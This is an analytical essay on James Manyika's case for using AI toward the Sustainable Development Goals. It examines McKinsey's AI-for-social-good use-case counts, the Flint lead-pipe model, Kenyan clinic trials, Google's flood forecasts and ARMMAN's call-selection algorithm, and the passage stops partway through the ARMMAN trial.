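# James Manyika on AI for Social Good and the Sustainable Development Goals

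## What the 2018 report counted and how

James Manyika, a computer scientist and former McKinsey consultant, has argued since 2018 for using artificial intelligence (AI) to advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). All United Nations member states adopted these 17 goals in September 2015, with a deadline of 2030. The goals range from ending extreme poverty and hunger to protecting the oceans, and they include 169 more specific targets. *Transforming our world*, the United Nations document that set out the goals, applies them to every country, rich or poor. The governments meant the goals to go far beyond the Millennium Development Goals, the shorter list that came before.

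Manyika's case starts from *Notes from the AI frontier: Applying AI for social good*, a November 2018 discussion paper from the McKinsey Global Institute, the business and economics research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. The firm's partners fund the institute, which takes no commissions from companies or governments. But McKinsey sells AI consulting, so it has a stake in how useful AI looks. Manyika was the institute's chairman and a senior partner of the firm when the paper came out. He wrote it with Michael Chui, Martin Harrysson, Roger Roberts, Rita Chung, Pieter Nel and Ashley van Heteren, and its numbers are the team's rather than his own.

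"AI for social good" means using AI on social or environmental problems rather than mainly for profit, though people dispute who gets to decide what is good. The 2018 report's main product was a list of about 160 such uses, called a use-case library. The report's two most often repeated claims, that AI can contribute to all 17 Sustainable Development Goals and that it could help hundreds of millions of people, both depend on that list.

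### Building the library

In the 2018 report, a use case is a type of social problem that one or more AI capabilities could help solve, whether or not anyone has tried using AI on it. Examples include detecting the sound of illegal logging in a forest and finding tax fraud in payment records.

Manyika and his co-authors looked for social uses of AI in two ways. They took problems that social-sector organisations already recognised and asked whether AI could help, and they also went through a list of 18 AI capabilities and asked which social problems each would suit. They drew on about 80 interviews and sorted the results into ten domains: crisis response, economic empowerment, education, the environment, equality and inclusion, health and hunger, checking information, infrastructure, public-sector management, and security and justice.

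In the 2018 report, "AI" meant only deep learning, in which a network with many layers of simple calculating units learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units. Fourteen of the 18 capabilities were ways of using such networks on images, text or sound. Three others were reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), content generation, and deep learning on ordinary tables of data. The last was a catch-all for other analytics, which fall outside the report's own definition of AI.

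The exact count was 156 use cases. For about a third of them, roughly 50, the authors knew of a deployment, meaning at least one real-world use of AI, however small. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Applying artificial intelligence for social good*, the condensed web version of the report, acknowledges that many of these deployments were feasibility tests.

The narrow definition of AI lowers that share. The authors had seen some form of advanced analytics at work in three-quarters of the use cases. In Flint, Michigan, for example, a machine-learning model was predicting which houses might still have lead water pipes, but it fell outside their definition because it did not use deep learning. So in roughly 40 percent of the library, AI would have to improve on simpler tools already in use. The authors thought deep learning would help in most of these cases but not all, because decision trees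 are easier to interpret than neural networks.

### Usage frequency

A plain count gives every use case the same weight, whether it would affect a hundred people or a billion. The authors wanted some measure of size, but they considered human suffering and its relief "impossible to gauge and compare". As a stand-in, they used usage frequency, the number of times a year a trained model would run.

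The estimate multiplies the number of cases to judge, such as students, patients or nature reserves, by the number of times a year the model would run for each, capped at about once an hour. The report gives the result on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so one extra point means ten times as many runs.

Take the drones that look for poachers at night. The authors' inputs were 307 wildlife sanctuaries and 720 runs a night, which is what one run a minute would give over twelve hours. The report supplies these inputs, and the totals that follow are a reconstruction from them rather than published figures:

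- Without the cap, 307 × 720 × 365 comes to about 81 million runs a year, or 7.9 on the logarithmic scale.
- With the cap of one run an hour, 307 × 24 × 365 comes to about 2.7 million runs, or 6.4 on the scale.

Elsewhere, the report gives the number of students in the world as about 1.5 billion. A model that predicts which students will drop out of school, run once a month for each student, would run about 18 billion times a year (10.3 on the scale), around 6,700 times the capped figure for the drones.

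It is hard to say what the 6,700-to-1 ratio between predicting dropouts and catching poachers shows about social value, and the report did not conclude that predicting dropouts does 6,700 times as much good. If schools found that one prediction a year worked as well as twelve, the use case would lose a full point on the scale, but no student would be worse off. A drone run that misses a poacher adds as much to the total as one that finds him, and a correct warning about a student counts just as much when no teacher has time to act on it. In McKinsey's *From tracking poachers to boosting donations, AI works for social good*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Chui made a similar point about the last stage, saying that better insight from AI does nothing for social good "unless you can change conditions on the ground".

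The measure also understates the value of AI used in emergencies. *Using AI to help achieve Sustainable Development Goals* (2019), an article by Chui, Chung and van Heteren for the UN Development Programme, describes how rescue workers used object-detection software on satellite images to find passable roads after Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017. Such software runs only during disasters, so its usage frequency will be low even if each run saves lives.

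The measure seems defensible for a more modest use. The report uses it to compare AI capabilities with one another across the ten domains, which can show a funder which techniques many projects would rely on heavily. Within computer vision, image classification and object detection stood out. This can help a funder decide which tools to build or which engineers to train. But the measure reflects demand for a technique, while the report presents it as a proxy for impact.

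### Matching the library to the goals

The report first sorted its library of use cases into ten domains of its own because the SDGs, unlike those domains, have no direct connection with the use of AI. It then matched the use cases to the goals, and 135 fitted at least one goal while 21 fitted none. Good health and well-being (Goal 3) had 29 cases, peace, justice and strong institutions (Goal 16) had 24, and life below water (Goal 14) had one.

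The report had at least one use case for every goal, so it could say that existing AI capabilities might contribute to all 17. This claim is correct but weak, because a use case only had to support some aspect of a goal, and the goals are broad enough to cover most of what governments and charities do. One idea about the oceans was enough to include Goal 14.

In the McKinsey Global Institute's web version, the authors warned that a low number for a goal reflects the library rather than how far AI applies to that goal, and that the chart is not a comprehensive evaluation of AI's potential. The same caution applies to the high numbers. The chart may show twenty-nine cases for health because AI suits medicine, or equally because medical researchers publish a lot or health has better data than other fields. The chart cannot separate these explanations, so it is poor evidence for steering money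 towards one goal over another.

### Could AI help hundreds of millions of people?

The claim about people, unlike the claim about goals, rests on the size of the groups who have a given problem. More than 400 million people have diabetes, and an estimated 250 million have impaired sight, so a device for either group could "potentially" help hundreds of millions. The authors wrote that the wearable device for diabetes would have to be "sufficiently affordable", and three of them wrote in the article for UNDP that it could help diabetics "in theory". The authors did not estimate how many of the 400 million would own such a device, get a useful result from it and then receive treatment.

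The report's figure of 400 million is too high because it includes people who already know they have diabetes, and a device that detects the disease helps only those who don't. *DeepHeart* (Ballinger, Hsieh and colleagues, 2018) cited an estimate that 45.8 percent of diabetes cases are undiagnosed. At that rate, about 183 million of the 400 million could learn something new from a detector, which is still a very large group.

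Manyika and his co-authors also drew on *DeepHeart* when they wrote that AI-enabled wearables could already detect potential early signs of diabetes with 85 percent accuracy. The study was a collaboration between Cardiogram, a start-up with a heart-rate app for the Apple Watch, and the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers recruited 14,011 users of the app, 462 of whom had diabetes. They trained a neural network on week-long records of heart rate and step counts, then tested whether it could tell people with a diagnosis from those without in a separate set of participants.

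For diabetes, the network had a c-statistic, also known as the area under the ROC curve, of 0.8451. The c-statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person with diabetes than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. It can differ greatly from accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are right. If the 462 were the only people with diabetes among the 14,011 participants, a program that declared everyone healthy would have been right 96.7 percent of the time, but it would have found no one with diabetes and its c-statistic would have been 0.5.

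Engadget's *Data from wearables helped teach an AI to spot signs of diabetes* (2018) had made the same mistake months before the report, giving the result as "nearly 85 percent accuracy". The mistake is easy to make from the abstract of *DeepHeart*, which refers to "high accuracy" and then gives 0.8451 without naming the statistic.

The claim about "early signs" is a bigger problem than the claim about "accuracy". Ballinger and colleagues took their diagnoses from health surveys, so the network learned to recognise people whose doctors had already found the disease. Such people may be taking medication that changes the heart's rhythm. The researchers themselves noted that a model may detect the treatment along with the illness, and gave the example of beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. They did not test the network on people with undiagnosed diabetes, the group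 a screening device is meant to find.

Deep learning also did not account for most of the result. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, scored 0.7906 using 13 heart-rate measures that the researchers had designed by hand. This gave about 84 percent of the neural network's improvement over chance. The 2018 report counted only deep learning as AI, so by its definition AI contributed the remaining 0.05 of the score.

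The study does support its authors' narrower proposal that wearables might identify a high-risk group, who would then go for proper diagnostic tests. This could be useful and cheap. How many people it would help depends on who wears the watches and who can get the tests.

### The 2024 recount

McKinsey repeated the exercise six years later. Manyika had moved to Google in 2022 and was not an author, but three of the original seven were: Chui, Roberts and van Heteren. Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues (2024), in *AI for social good*, counted 600 use cases. They knew of at least one deployment for 492 of these, or 82 percent. Health was again far ahead, with 165 use cases and deployments for 128 of them. (The acknowledgements mention a research collaboration with Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Manyika's new employer.)

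Comparing these figures with the 2018 report overstates the growth, because the team also revised the old library. They added 13 use cases that organisations had been piloting in 2018 but the first count had missed, and they gave every use case a single primary goal, apparently including the 21 that had matched no goal.

| Use cases | 2018 report | 2018 library as revised in 2024 | 2024 library |
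|---|---|---|---|
| All | 156 | 171 | 600 |
| Health (Goal 3) | 29 | 43 | 165 |
| Peace and justice (Goal 16) | 24 | 28 | 55 |
| Life below water (Goal 14) | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| No goal | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The number of health cases grew almost sixfold by the original count and a little under fourfold by the revised one. Ocean cases rose from 1 to 26, which supports the warning in the 2018 report. The single case had reflected what was in the library, and AI had more to offer the oceans than the first chart suggested.

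The rise in deployments is harder to interpret because the starting point is uncertain and the definition of AI appears to have loosened. Bankhwal and colleagues wrote that "only a small fraction" of the use cases had reached deployment in 2018, but the share given in the 2018 report was about one-third. One of the 2024 examples relies on a "restless multi-armed bandit", a mathematical method for deciding whom to contact when staff cannot contact everyone, which is not deep learning. If the later count includes methods that the earlier one excluded, it may be fairer to compare the 82 percent with the three-quarters of use cases that already had some form of advanced analytics in 2018, which would make the rise much smaller.

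The team's sources probably also affected how many of its use cases had a deployment. They included a list of 100 leading AI projects, a database of grants and a UN survey of its own AI activities. Most use cases collected from lists of existing projects will have a deployment.

"At least one deployment" means that some organisation has tried the idea on a real problem, which is more than can be said for most of the 2018 library under its own definition. It does not show how many people the project reached, whether it is still running or whether anyone was better off, and the critics' complaint that such counts leave out harm applies here too. According to McKinsey's *From job placement to disaster relief*, most of the deployed solutions "are still in early pilot phases". Bankhwal and colleagues surveyed roughly 60 experts, of whom 72 percent thought that most work in the field had gone into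 research and innovation rather than adoption and scaling.

The figure of 492 does not measure whether the deployments work, but a few of them are large and at least one has good evidence behind it. In Kenya, more than two million new and expectant mothers have enrolled in PROMPTS, a text-message service from the non-profit Jacaranda Health that uses AI to sort their questions and pass urgent ones to a help desk. In India, the non-profit ARMMAN sends recorded health advice to pregnant women by phone, and 40 percent of them used to drop out before giving birth. ARMMAN and Google researchers built the bandit model to choose which women should get a personal call from staff. In a randomised trial, dropout was 32 percent lower among women the model selected than among women staff called in simple rotation.

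## The obstacles the report named and where they stand now

Few projects in McKinsey's library have grown as large as the text and phone services for mothers in Kenya and India. In the 2018 report, Manyika and his co-authors listed 18 bottlenecks that keep technically possible uses of AI from helping anyone, and sorted them into four groups by importance. They ranked access to data, expert talent and "last-mile" implementation highest. Last-mile implementation is the work of getting people to use, understand and maintain a finished model. They put computing power among the barriers that were shrinking.

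### The three largest bottlenecks

Often the data existed but someone else owned it. The McKinsey Global Institute's web version lists phone companies, satellite operators, social media platforms, banks, hospitals and governments among the owners. Privacy rules stop some from sharing, others charge more than a charity can pay, and inertia alone may keep public offices from sharing.

A shortage of AI talent was an obstacle for slightly less than half of the use cases in the library. According to the report, a data scientist or a software developer with some AI experience could handle the rest. The harder cases combined several AI capabilities or types of data and needed people with doctorates or long experience, whom companies were also trying to hire.

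Last-mile problems begin when the people who built an AI tool leave. The report's example was a federal agency's tool that fell out of use. An organisation without engineers cannot repair a model when conditions change, and if none of its staff understand the model's output, they may trust it too much.

The report also named four risks. A model may treat some groups unfairly, expose private information, do harm through error or misuse, or produce decisions that nobody can explain. When Bankhwal and colleagues asked experts about risks in 2024, the top concerns were much the same. Respondents from non-profits worried more than the others about explaining a model's decisions (55 percent against 45) and far less about infringing intellectual property (9 percent against 32).

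The report offered a ten-step checklist for organisations that still wanted to go ahead, and the first three steps are for deciding whether the problem needs AI at all. That question is worth asking about the lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, one of the report's own examples.

### Flint's lead pipes

In April 2014, state-appointed managers switched Flint's water supply to the local river to save money. Officials failed to treat the water properly, so it corroded the pipes and exposed residents to lead for nearly two years before the authorities dealt with the problem. The state and federal governments then put more than $125 million towards replacing service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main.

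Nobody knew which of the city's 55,893 parcels had lead pipes. Officials found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in a basement, but the cards were unreliable. In one early round of digging, crews found lead at 165 of 171 homes, while the records had indicated lead at only 40 percent of them.

In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe the model they built to find the remaining hazardous pipes. It estimated the probability of hazardous pipes at each home from the building's age, value and location, the old records and other data. The main part was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A second statistical layer adjusted the estimates by neighbourhood, pulling them towards the city average where crews had dug few holes.

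The researchers then had to choose which homes to inspect. Digging up a harmless copper pipe cost about $2,500 and a full replacement cost $5,000, but a truck with a water jet and a vacuum hose could expose a short stretch of pipe for as little as $250. Their algorithm mostly chose homes where the model was unsure for these truck inspections, because those results would improve the model most. Replacement crews would go to the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes, and every result was added to the model's data.

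The model was right about 91.6 percent of the 1,606 homes that the researchers had held back for testing. The error rates they give are consistent with that figure only if the model caught 97 percent of the hazardous pipes and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the safe ones (one passage swaps the two labels). On that reading, about 77 percent of the test homes had hazardous pipes, so calling every pipe hazardous would have been right about 77 percent of the time.

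The best-known number from Flint, a fall in needless replacement visits from 18.8 to 2 percent, comes from a simulation, although the 2018 report credited it to the model's use in the city. Abernethy and colleagues used data from some 6,500 homes where crews had already identified the pipes, and compared the algorithm's choices with the city's. They estimated that the algorithm would save 10.7 percent per replaced pipe, or about $11 million over 18,000 homes. In the real programme, the researchers had wide discretion over the cheap inspections but less influence over which homes got new pipes, because those decisions were more political.

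Much of the simulated saving may have been possible without a model. In the researchers' example of 1,000 homes, 770 of them with hazardous pipes, sending the $250 truck to every home first, without any prediction, would cost $5,325 per replaced pipe. The city's real figure was $5,818 and the simulated one was $5,196, so inspections alone would have brought roughly four-fifths of the saving. This rough comparison overstates the trucks' benefit, because they cannot dig through pavement and failed 20 to 25 percent of the time, but it is the kind of calculation that the checklist's first steps call for.

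### When Flint dropped the model

The model's value became clearer after the city stopped using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that in 2017 crews had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them. It calls this 70 percent accuracy, but the figure is a hit rate, the share of digs that find a hazardous pipe.

The city then signed a $5 million contract with the engineering firm AECOM to run the programme and stopped taking the researchers' free help, Bridge Michigan reported. AECOM went block by block instead, according to The Irish Times' *AI at forefront of huge Flint pipe reconstruction effort*. By mid-December 2018, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567 of them, or 15 percent, according to figures from The Atlantic quoted in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*.

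AECOM's hit rate was low even though homes likely to have lead were still left to excavate, according to a comparison of voting precincts in *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020). The five precincts where AECOM dug most had 1,565 excavations, although the model predicted lead at no more than 35 percent of homes in any of them. The five precincts with the highest predictions, all above 80 percent, had 74 excavations in total. The head of AECOM's project told the city council that his team had received only a map of likely lead areas, but Webb and colleagues write that the firm had the precinct figures.

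They also give a formula for the cost of each replaced pipe. A replacement cost $5,000 and a wasted dig by then cost $3,000, so the total is 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars, where r is the hit rate. That comes to about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70 percent and $22,000 at 15 percent.

The city had reasons to distrust a ranked list. Residents complained that crews replaced their neighbours' pipes and left theirs in the ground, and WaterWorld wrote that project managers could hardly tell them to trust a model with their families' health. Karen Weaver, the mayor at the time, later said that people distrusted the government more than the model and that the city had not wanted to miss anyone. Her concern about missing people was justified, since even on the test data the model missed 3 percent of hazardous pipes. Michigan Public (2019) reported that Schwartz himself welcomed the plan to check every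 line and argued only that the city should use the model to set the order.

A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, forced the city to bring the model back in 2019, and hit rates nearly returned to their earlier level. Abernethy and Schwartz had a stake in that finding, because in 2019 they founded BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions to cities. There was also no randomised comparison. Still, hit rates collapsed when the model was dropped and recovered when it came back. Together with the precinct figures from the period in between, this makes a fairly strong case that the model helped crews find lead sooner.

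A federal court had ordered replacements at 18,000 homes by 2019. The city missed that deadline and later ones, and in March 2024 the court found it in contempt, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The state took over the remaining work that year. Crews inspected the last line in the summer of 2026, and Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) gives the final count: about 31,930 addresses excavated, 11,600 lead lines replaced, 1,380 cut and capped, and 18,950 lines that were already copper.

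Flint eventually dug nearly everywhere, and a better order of digging saves much less money when crews visit every address. But it gets to lead pipes sooner, which in this case spares families years of possible exposure.

The early numbers also proved hard to interpret. In late 2016 the researchers estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines would need replacing, but the city's final count was about 13,000. The two figures do not cover quite the same homes, since about a third of Flint's houses stood empty. The first digs were also concentrated in three neighbourhoods that officials already suspected, a bias the researchers had warned about.

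Much less is publicly known about SPOT, the system behind the report's anti-poaching drones. Researchers at the University of Southern California built it to detect people and animals in thermal video at night, so that nobody had to watch a screen all night. In 2018 they described a field test and a plan for wider use in a national park in Botswana. Such a test can show that the detector works outside the laboratory, but not whether poachers killed fewer animals.

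### Data, talent and money since 2018

The bottlenecks of 2018 "are largely still the same challenges today", Bankhwal and colleagues wrote in 2024. They asked the experts in their survey, who came from 48 organisations, to pick the five largest obstacles to using AI for the goals:

| Obstacle | Share of experts who put it in their top five |
|---|---|
| Data availability, access and quality | 73% |
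| AI talent | 48% |
| Organisations' receptiveness and management of change | 43% |
| Funding | 37% |
| Access to computing capacity | 20% |
| Access to robust models | 13% |

The low score for access to models is consistent with the largest technical change since 2018, the arrival of general-purpose models such as those behind today's chatbots. In 2018, most use cases needed a network trained for the purpose, which required labelled examples and someone who knew how to train it. A general-purpose model is already trained, and users can instruct it in ordinary language. For work with text, such as translating advice or sorting questions, this removes much of the need for labelled data and for people with doctorates. These models also help small organisations write their own software.

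Organisations still need AI skills, though, because someone has to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. In a Google survey of more than 4,000 non-profits, cited by Bankhwal and colleagues, 40 percent said that nobody in the organisation had any education in AI.

General-purpose models do even less about data that nobody has collected or that the owner will not release. Crews in Flint had to dig to find out what lay under a particular yard, because a model could not learn that from any amount of internet text. In Togo, the obstacle was that phone companies owned the data. The government wanted to send emergency payments to poor people during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the companies agreed to provide records of how people used their phones. If they had refused, a better model would not have helped. With these records and satellite data, a machine-learning model helped find and pay roughly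 140,000 people. It reached 8 to 14 percent more eligible recipients than the rule-based alternative.

Funding was not among the top three obstacles in 2018, but the 2024 figures suggest it deserves more attention. Bankhwal and colleagues analysed 1,159 foundation grants made between 2018 and 2023 for AI projects related to the goals. Only 10 percent went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries. The database covers mainly American foundations, and a charity with its head office in London may do all its work in Malawi, so the figure doesn't show where the benefits went. It is better evidence of who controls the projects. Fifty-five percent of the grants were for $250,000 or less, which may pay for a pilot but rarely for a national service.

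Private investment is far larger, but it is less clear that it supports the goals. In clean energy and climate action, more than half of the private capital in the analysis went to autonomous vehicles. Developing countries other than China had 7 percent of the companies and received 3 percent of the funding.

### Is computing power still a shrinking barrier?

Manyika now describes computing power differently from the report he co-wrote. In *James Manyika*, a June 2026 interview in Scientific American, he said that training AI models takes data and computing "resources that most academic and national labs do not currently possess".

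The two statements can both be true if they concern different users. In 2018 a social project typically needed to train a modest model for one task, which was getting cheaper. XGBoost, the method used in Flint, does not need a supercomputer. In 2026 Manyika was talking about scientists and the training of models, and the largest models have become so expensive that few institutions outside the big companies can build one.

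A charity that rents a finished model pays for each use but not for the training. Bankhwal and colleagues found computing cheaper in 2024 than in 2018 but still too expensive for many non-profits, and they warned that the cost of running recent generative models at scale could widen the gap. The 2018 assessment therefore holds up reasonably well for small, specialised models, but no longer holds for anyone who wants to build a leading general-purpose model without depending on a company that owns one.

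For science, Manyika proposes closer partnership between academic researchers and the leading AI companies. This would give more scientists access to the computers, but the companies, one of which employs Manyika as a senior vice president, would still control them.

### The last mile in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has provided the best evidence so far on last-mile deployment of a general-purpose model. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician types notes on a patient. An OpenAI language model checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decides how to respond.

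The first large study, in 2025, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians then judged the records without knowing which group each case came from, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so 100 diagnostic errors would become 84. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* reports that OpenAI funded the study.

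OpenAI credits the result to a capable model, a design that fitted the clinicians' routine, and active work to get them to use it. The last two are what the 2018 report meant by last-mile implementation. Over time, the share of treatment plans that set off a red alert fell by 10 to 15 percentage points among clinicians with the tool, and Citizen Digital reports no such trend in the other group. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from its warnings, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the work put into introducing it.

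A lower error count does not necessarily mean healthier patients. The reviewers worked from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings even if the care stayed the same.

A later randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in the summer of 2026, measured patient outcomes. It covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Penda clinics, with 52 clinical officers using AI Consult and 51 working without it. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2 percent of encounters with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, which is no measurable difference. Documentation and treatment planning did improve.

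A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch signs of an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A single case like this may not change a short-term average, even if it matters enormously to the family.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement. If the encounters split evenly, the gap between the groups is about ten patients, and chance could shift the difference by around half a percentage point in either direction. The researchers would have needed more than 21,000 encounters to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, and even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

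## Manyika's case for the goals at Google and the United Nations

In the 2018 report, Manyika and his co-authors asked where AI could help. Since joining Google in January 2022, he has argued more about what companies and governments should do. Pieced together from his posts, essays and interviews, the argument runs like this:

1. The world is far behind on the SDGs.
2. AI can speed up progress towards them.
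3. The benefits will not spread by themselves.
4. So companies and governments have to direct AI towards the goals and share access to it.

Manyika (2022) wrote in *Our commitment on using AI to accelerate progress on global development goals* that no country was on track to meet all the goals by 2030. In a discussion of the spread of benefits, published on Google's *Responsible AI* page, he told a panel moderator that "none of these gains are automatic or even guaranteed" in rich or poor countries.

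### How far behind are the goals?

The UN's latest figures support the claim that the world is behind. According to the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), 139 of the 169 targets have enough data to show a trend:

| Progress since 2015 | Share of the 139 targets |
|---|---|
| On track | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

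The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network, put the share on track at 16 percent in its own estimate, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

The world is very far from meeting some of the goals. In 2023, 197 women died for every 100,000 live births, against a target of 70 by 2030. Meeting the target would require the rate to fall by 14.8 percent every year. A larger share of the world's people was undernourished in 2024 (8.2 percent) than in 2015 (7.7 percent).

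The UN's explanation of why the goals are behind supports the rest of the argument less well. The UN blames wars, debt, climate change and falling aid, which dropped by a record 23 percent in 2025. Developing countries are short of about $4 trillion a year for the goals. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) does call for AI, but as one digital technology among many measures, including debt and finance reform, renewable energy, gender equality and peace. Better forecasts or diagnoses can make a health budget go further, but they can't replace the budget and do very little about a war.

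### The $25 million pledge

In September 2022, as the UN General Assembly opened, Google announced its main programme for the goals, AI for the Global Goals. It offered $25 million to non-profits and social enterprises, and teams of Google employees could join a project for up to six months. Grantees had to make their work open source so that others could build on it.

These terms address some of the obstacles in the 2018 report fairly well. Visiting engineers ease the shortage of talent, and open code means the next charity doesn't have to start from scratch. But six months is a short stay, since problems usually start after the engineers leave.

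In September 2023 Google.org chose 15 projects, including one from Jacaranda Health, which runs the text-message service for mothers in Kenya. An even split would give each project about $1.7 million, far more than most foundation grants for AI and the goals. The whole pledge is about 1/160,000 of the yearly financing gap. Nobody expected it to fill the gap, so its value depends on whether the projects help others achieve more with the money they spend.

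Manyika wrote in a post that, with Google's money and AI, grantees could "cut in half the time or cost" of reaching their goals. He attributed this to what Google had learned from earlier grants but included no figures, although a funder could measure and publish a halving of cost.

### What Manyika told Fortune

On the day of the pledge, Fortune published an interview in which Manyika also addressed Google's treatment of its own AI ethics researchers. Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, reports that in 2020 Google refused to let Timnit Gebru and her team publish a paper on the ethical problems of large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. The dispute ended with Google firing her, and months later the company also fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the ethics group. Manyika, who was not at Google then, called the way Gebru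 left "unfortunate" and said that "perhaps it could have been handled differently".

That answer is about manners more than substance. The harder question is whether a company should be able to stop its own researchers from publishing criticism of its products. This matters for Manyika's larger argument because he relies on companies to steer the technology well. He did say that he was struck by the amount of "angst" inside Google over how to use AI, and that he wished outsiders knew more about it.

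His main complaint was that people dwell on AI's problems and pass quickly over its benefits. He attributed about half of those problems to society rather than technology. He agreed that language models can repeat stereotypes, deceive people and spread misinformation, but he rejected the view that companies should stop building them, because that would deprive people who need them most. His example was machine translation for languages with little written material, such as Luganda in East Africa and Quechua in South America. It's a good example because few companies would have paid to build a separate translator for each of these languages, and a model that learns from many languages at once can apply patterns they share from one to another.

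Manyika's case was weaker on caution. He told Kahn that Google was holding back its most advanced language models for fear of misuse, contrasting this with throwing such systems "out into the world" to see what happens. Six months later, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn a huge audience, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. This suggests that competition can change how long a company waits, though it does not show that the release was reckless.

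### How Google chose its examples

Manyika and ten colleagues set out Google's evidence in a research brief, *AI in Action* (Gosselink, Brandt and colleagues, 2024). They drew on Google's work with consultancies including McKinsey, its own research, projects funded by Google.org, and outside publications. They gave no rule for choosing examples and described no failed projects.

The brief describes 13 projects by name. Nine are Google's own, including the protein-structure system AlphaFold, the flood-warning service Flood Hub and the reading app Read Along, and the other four come from organisations supported by Google.org. So the examples can show what Google and its grantees have built, but not how AI projects for the goals usually turn out.

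Most of the results in the brief also lack a comparison. In a pilot in India, 64 percent of participants with access to Read Along became better readers, but many children learning to read improve over a few months anyway. At John Jay College in New York, the graduation rate among seniors rose from 54 to 86 percent in two years after staff began using a model to find students at risk of leaving. The programme may well have contributed to this large rise, but the college gave those students extra support, and the brief doesn't separate the effect of the support from that of the prediction.

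Gosselink and colleagues report more than 600 use cases, of which 125, or 23 percent, concern health. But 125 is 23 percent of about 543, and McKinsey's published library had 165 health cases, so the brief seems to mix two versions of the same list.

The brief ends with requests to policymakers for measures including "cloud-first" programmes, training in AI skills, better national data systems, and rules that let developers use publicly available information. A health ministry might benefit from all of these. Google would too, because it sells cloud computing and trains models on public information.

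### Flood forecasts

Google's flood forecasts are among Manyika's most frequent examples, and their coverage has grown quickly. In 2022 he wrote of alerts to more than 360 million people in India and Bangladesh. The 2024 brief reports coverage of 80 countries and 460 million people. *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the forecasts covered over 150 countries and places where more than 2 billion people live. These are counts of people living where a forecast exists. Many of them will never face a river flood, and others won't receive the warning or won't be able to act on it.

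The evidence on accuracy is good. Most rivers in poor countries have no gauges, so forecasters have little local data. Google's researchers trained a neural network on weather, terrain and the records of 5,680 gauges around the world, then tested it on rivers whose records they had held back. In *Nature* in 2024, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues compared the network with the Global Flood Awareness System, the leading existing forecast of its kind. Five days ahead, the network predicted extreme floods about as reliably as the older system did on the day itself, or better. Both systems still miss floods and raise false alarms, particularly for the rarest events.

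Far fewer studies measure what the warnings do for people. In 2022 Manyika told Kahn that the warnings had already saved lives, which is plausible, but the article gives no count. The most useful test comes from Bihar, a flood-prone state in India, where the economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande had local volunteers pass on Google's forecasts in some villages and not in others. They reported that the volunteers improved people's access to warnings and reduced medical costs. Because the forecasts existed for both sets of villages, the experiment measures the value of having local people deliver them. That work needs people and wages in every district, which expanding forecast coverage doesn't provide.

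### Whom should ARMMAN call?

ARMMAN, the Indian non-profit that provides recorded advice for mothers, has better evidence than any other grantee in the brief. Its staff can phone only a small share of the women each week, and the algorithm picks which ones.

The algorithm treats each woman as either listening or not listening, and estimates how likely she is to move between these two states with and without a call. ARMMAN knows little about a woman who has just enrolled, so the model bases its estimates for her on the behavior of earlier participants who were similar in age, education, income and other traits. The problem is a "restless" bandit because a woman's state can change even in weeks when nobody calls her.

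To rank the women, the algorithm computes a number for each of them called the Whittle index. Imagine that the programme earned a small reward λ every week it left a woman alone. The long-run value of each choice, when she is in state s, would be:

- no call: Q(s, 0) = r(s) + λ + β × (expected future value after no call)
- call: Q(s, 1) = r(s) + β × (expected future value after a call)

Here r(s) is 1 if she is listening and 0 if she isn't, and β is a number below 1 that makes later weeks count for less. The index is the reward for skipping her, λ, at which calling and skipping are worth the same. The more a call would help, the larger that reward has to be, so staff call the women with the highest index.

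Suppose one woman has a 10 percent chance of listening next week, which a call would raise to 15 percent, and another has a 30 percent chance, which a call would raise to 70 percent. The first woman is more likely to drop out, but calling the second would do far more good. Gosselink and colleagues describe the system as one that finds the women most at risk, which leaves out the cleverest part, that it chooses the women a call would help most.

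Mate, Madaan and colleagues reported the trial in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). They randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of similar size and followed them for seven weeks. Staff called women picked by the algorithm in one group, called women in rotation in another, and made no such calls in the third. The researchers measured "engagement drops", the cumulative weekly fall in the number of women listening.

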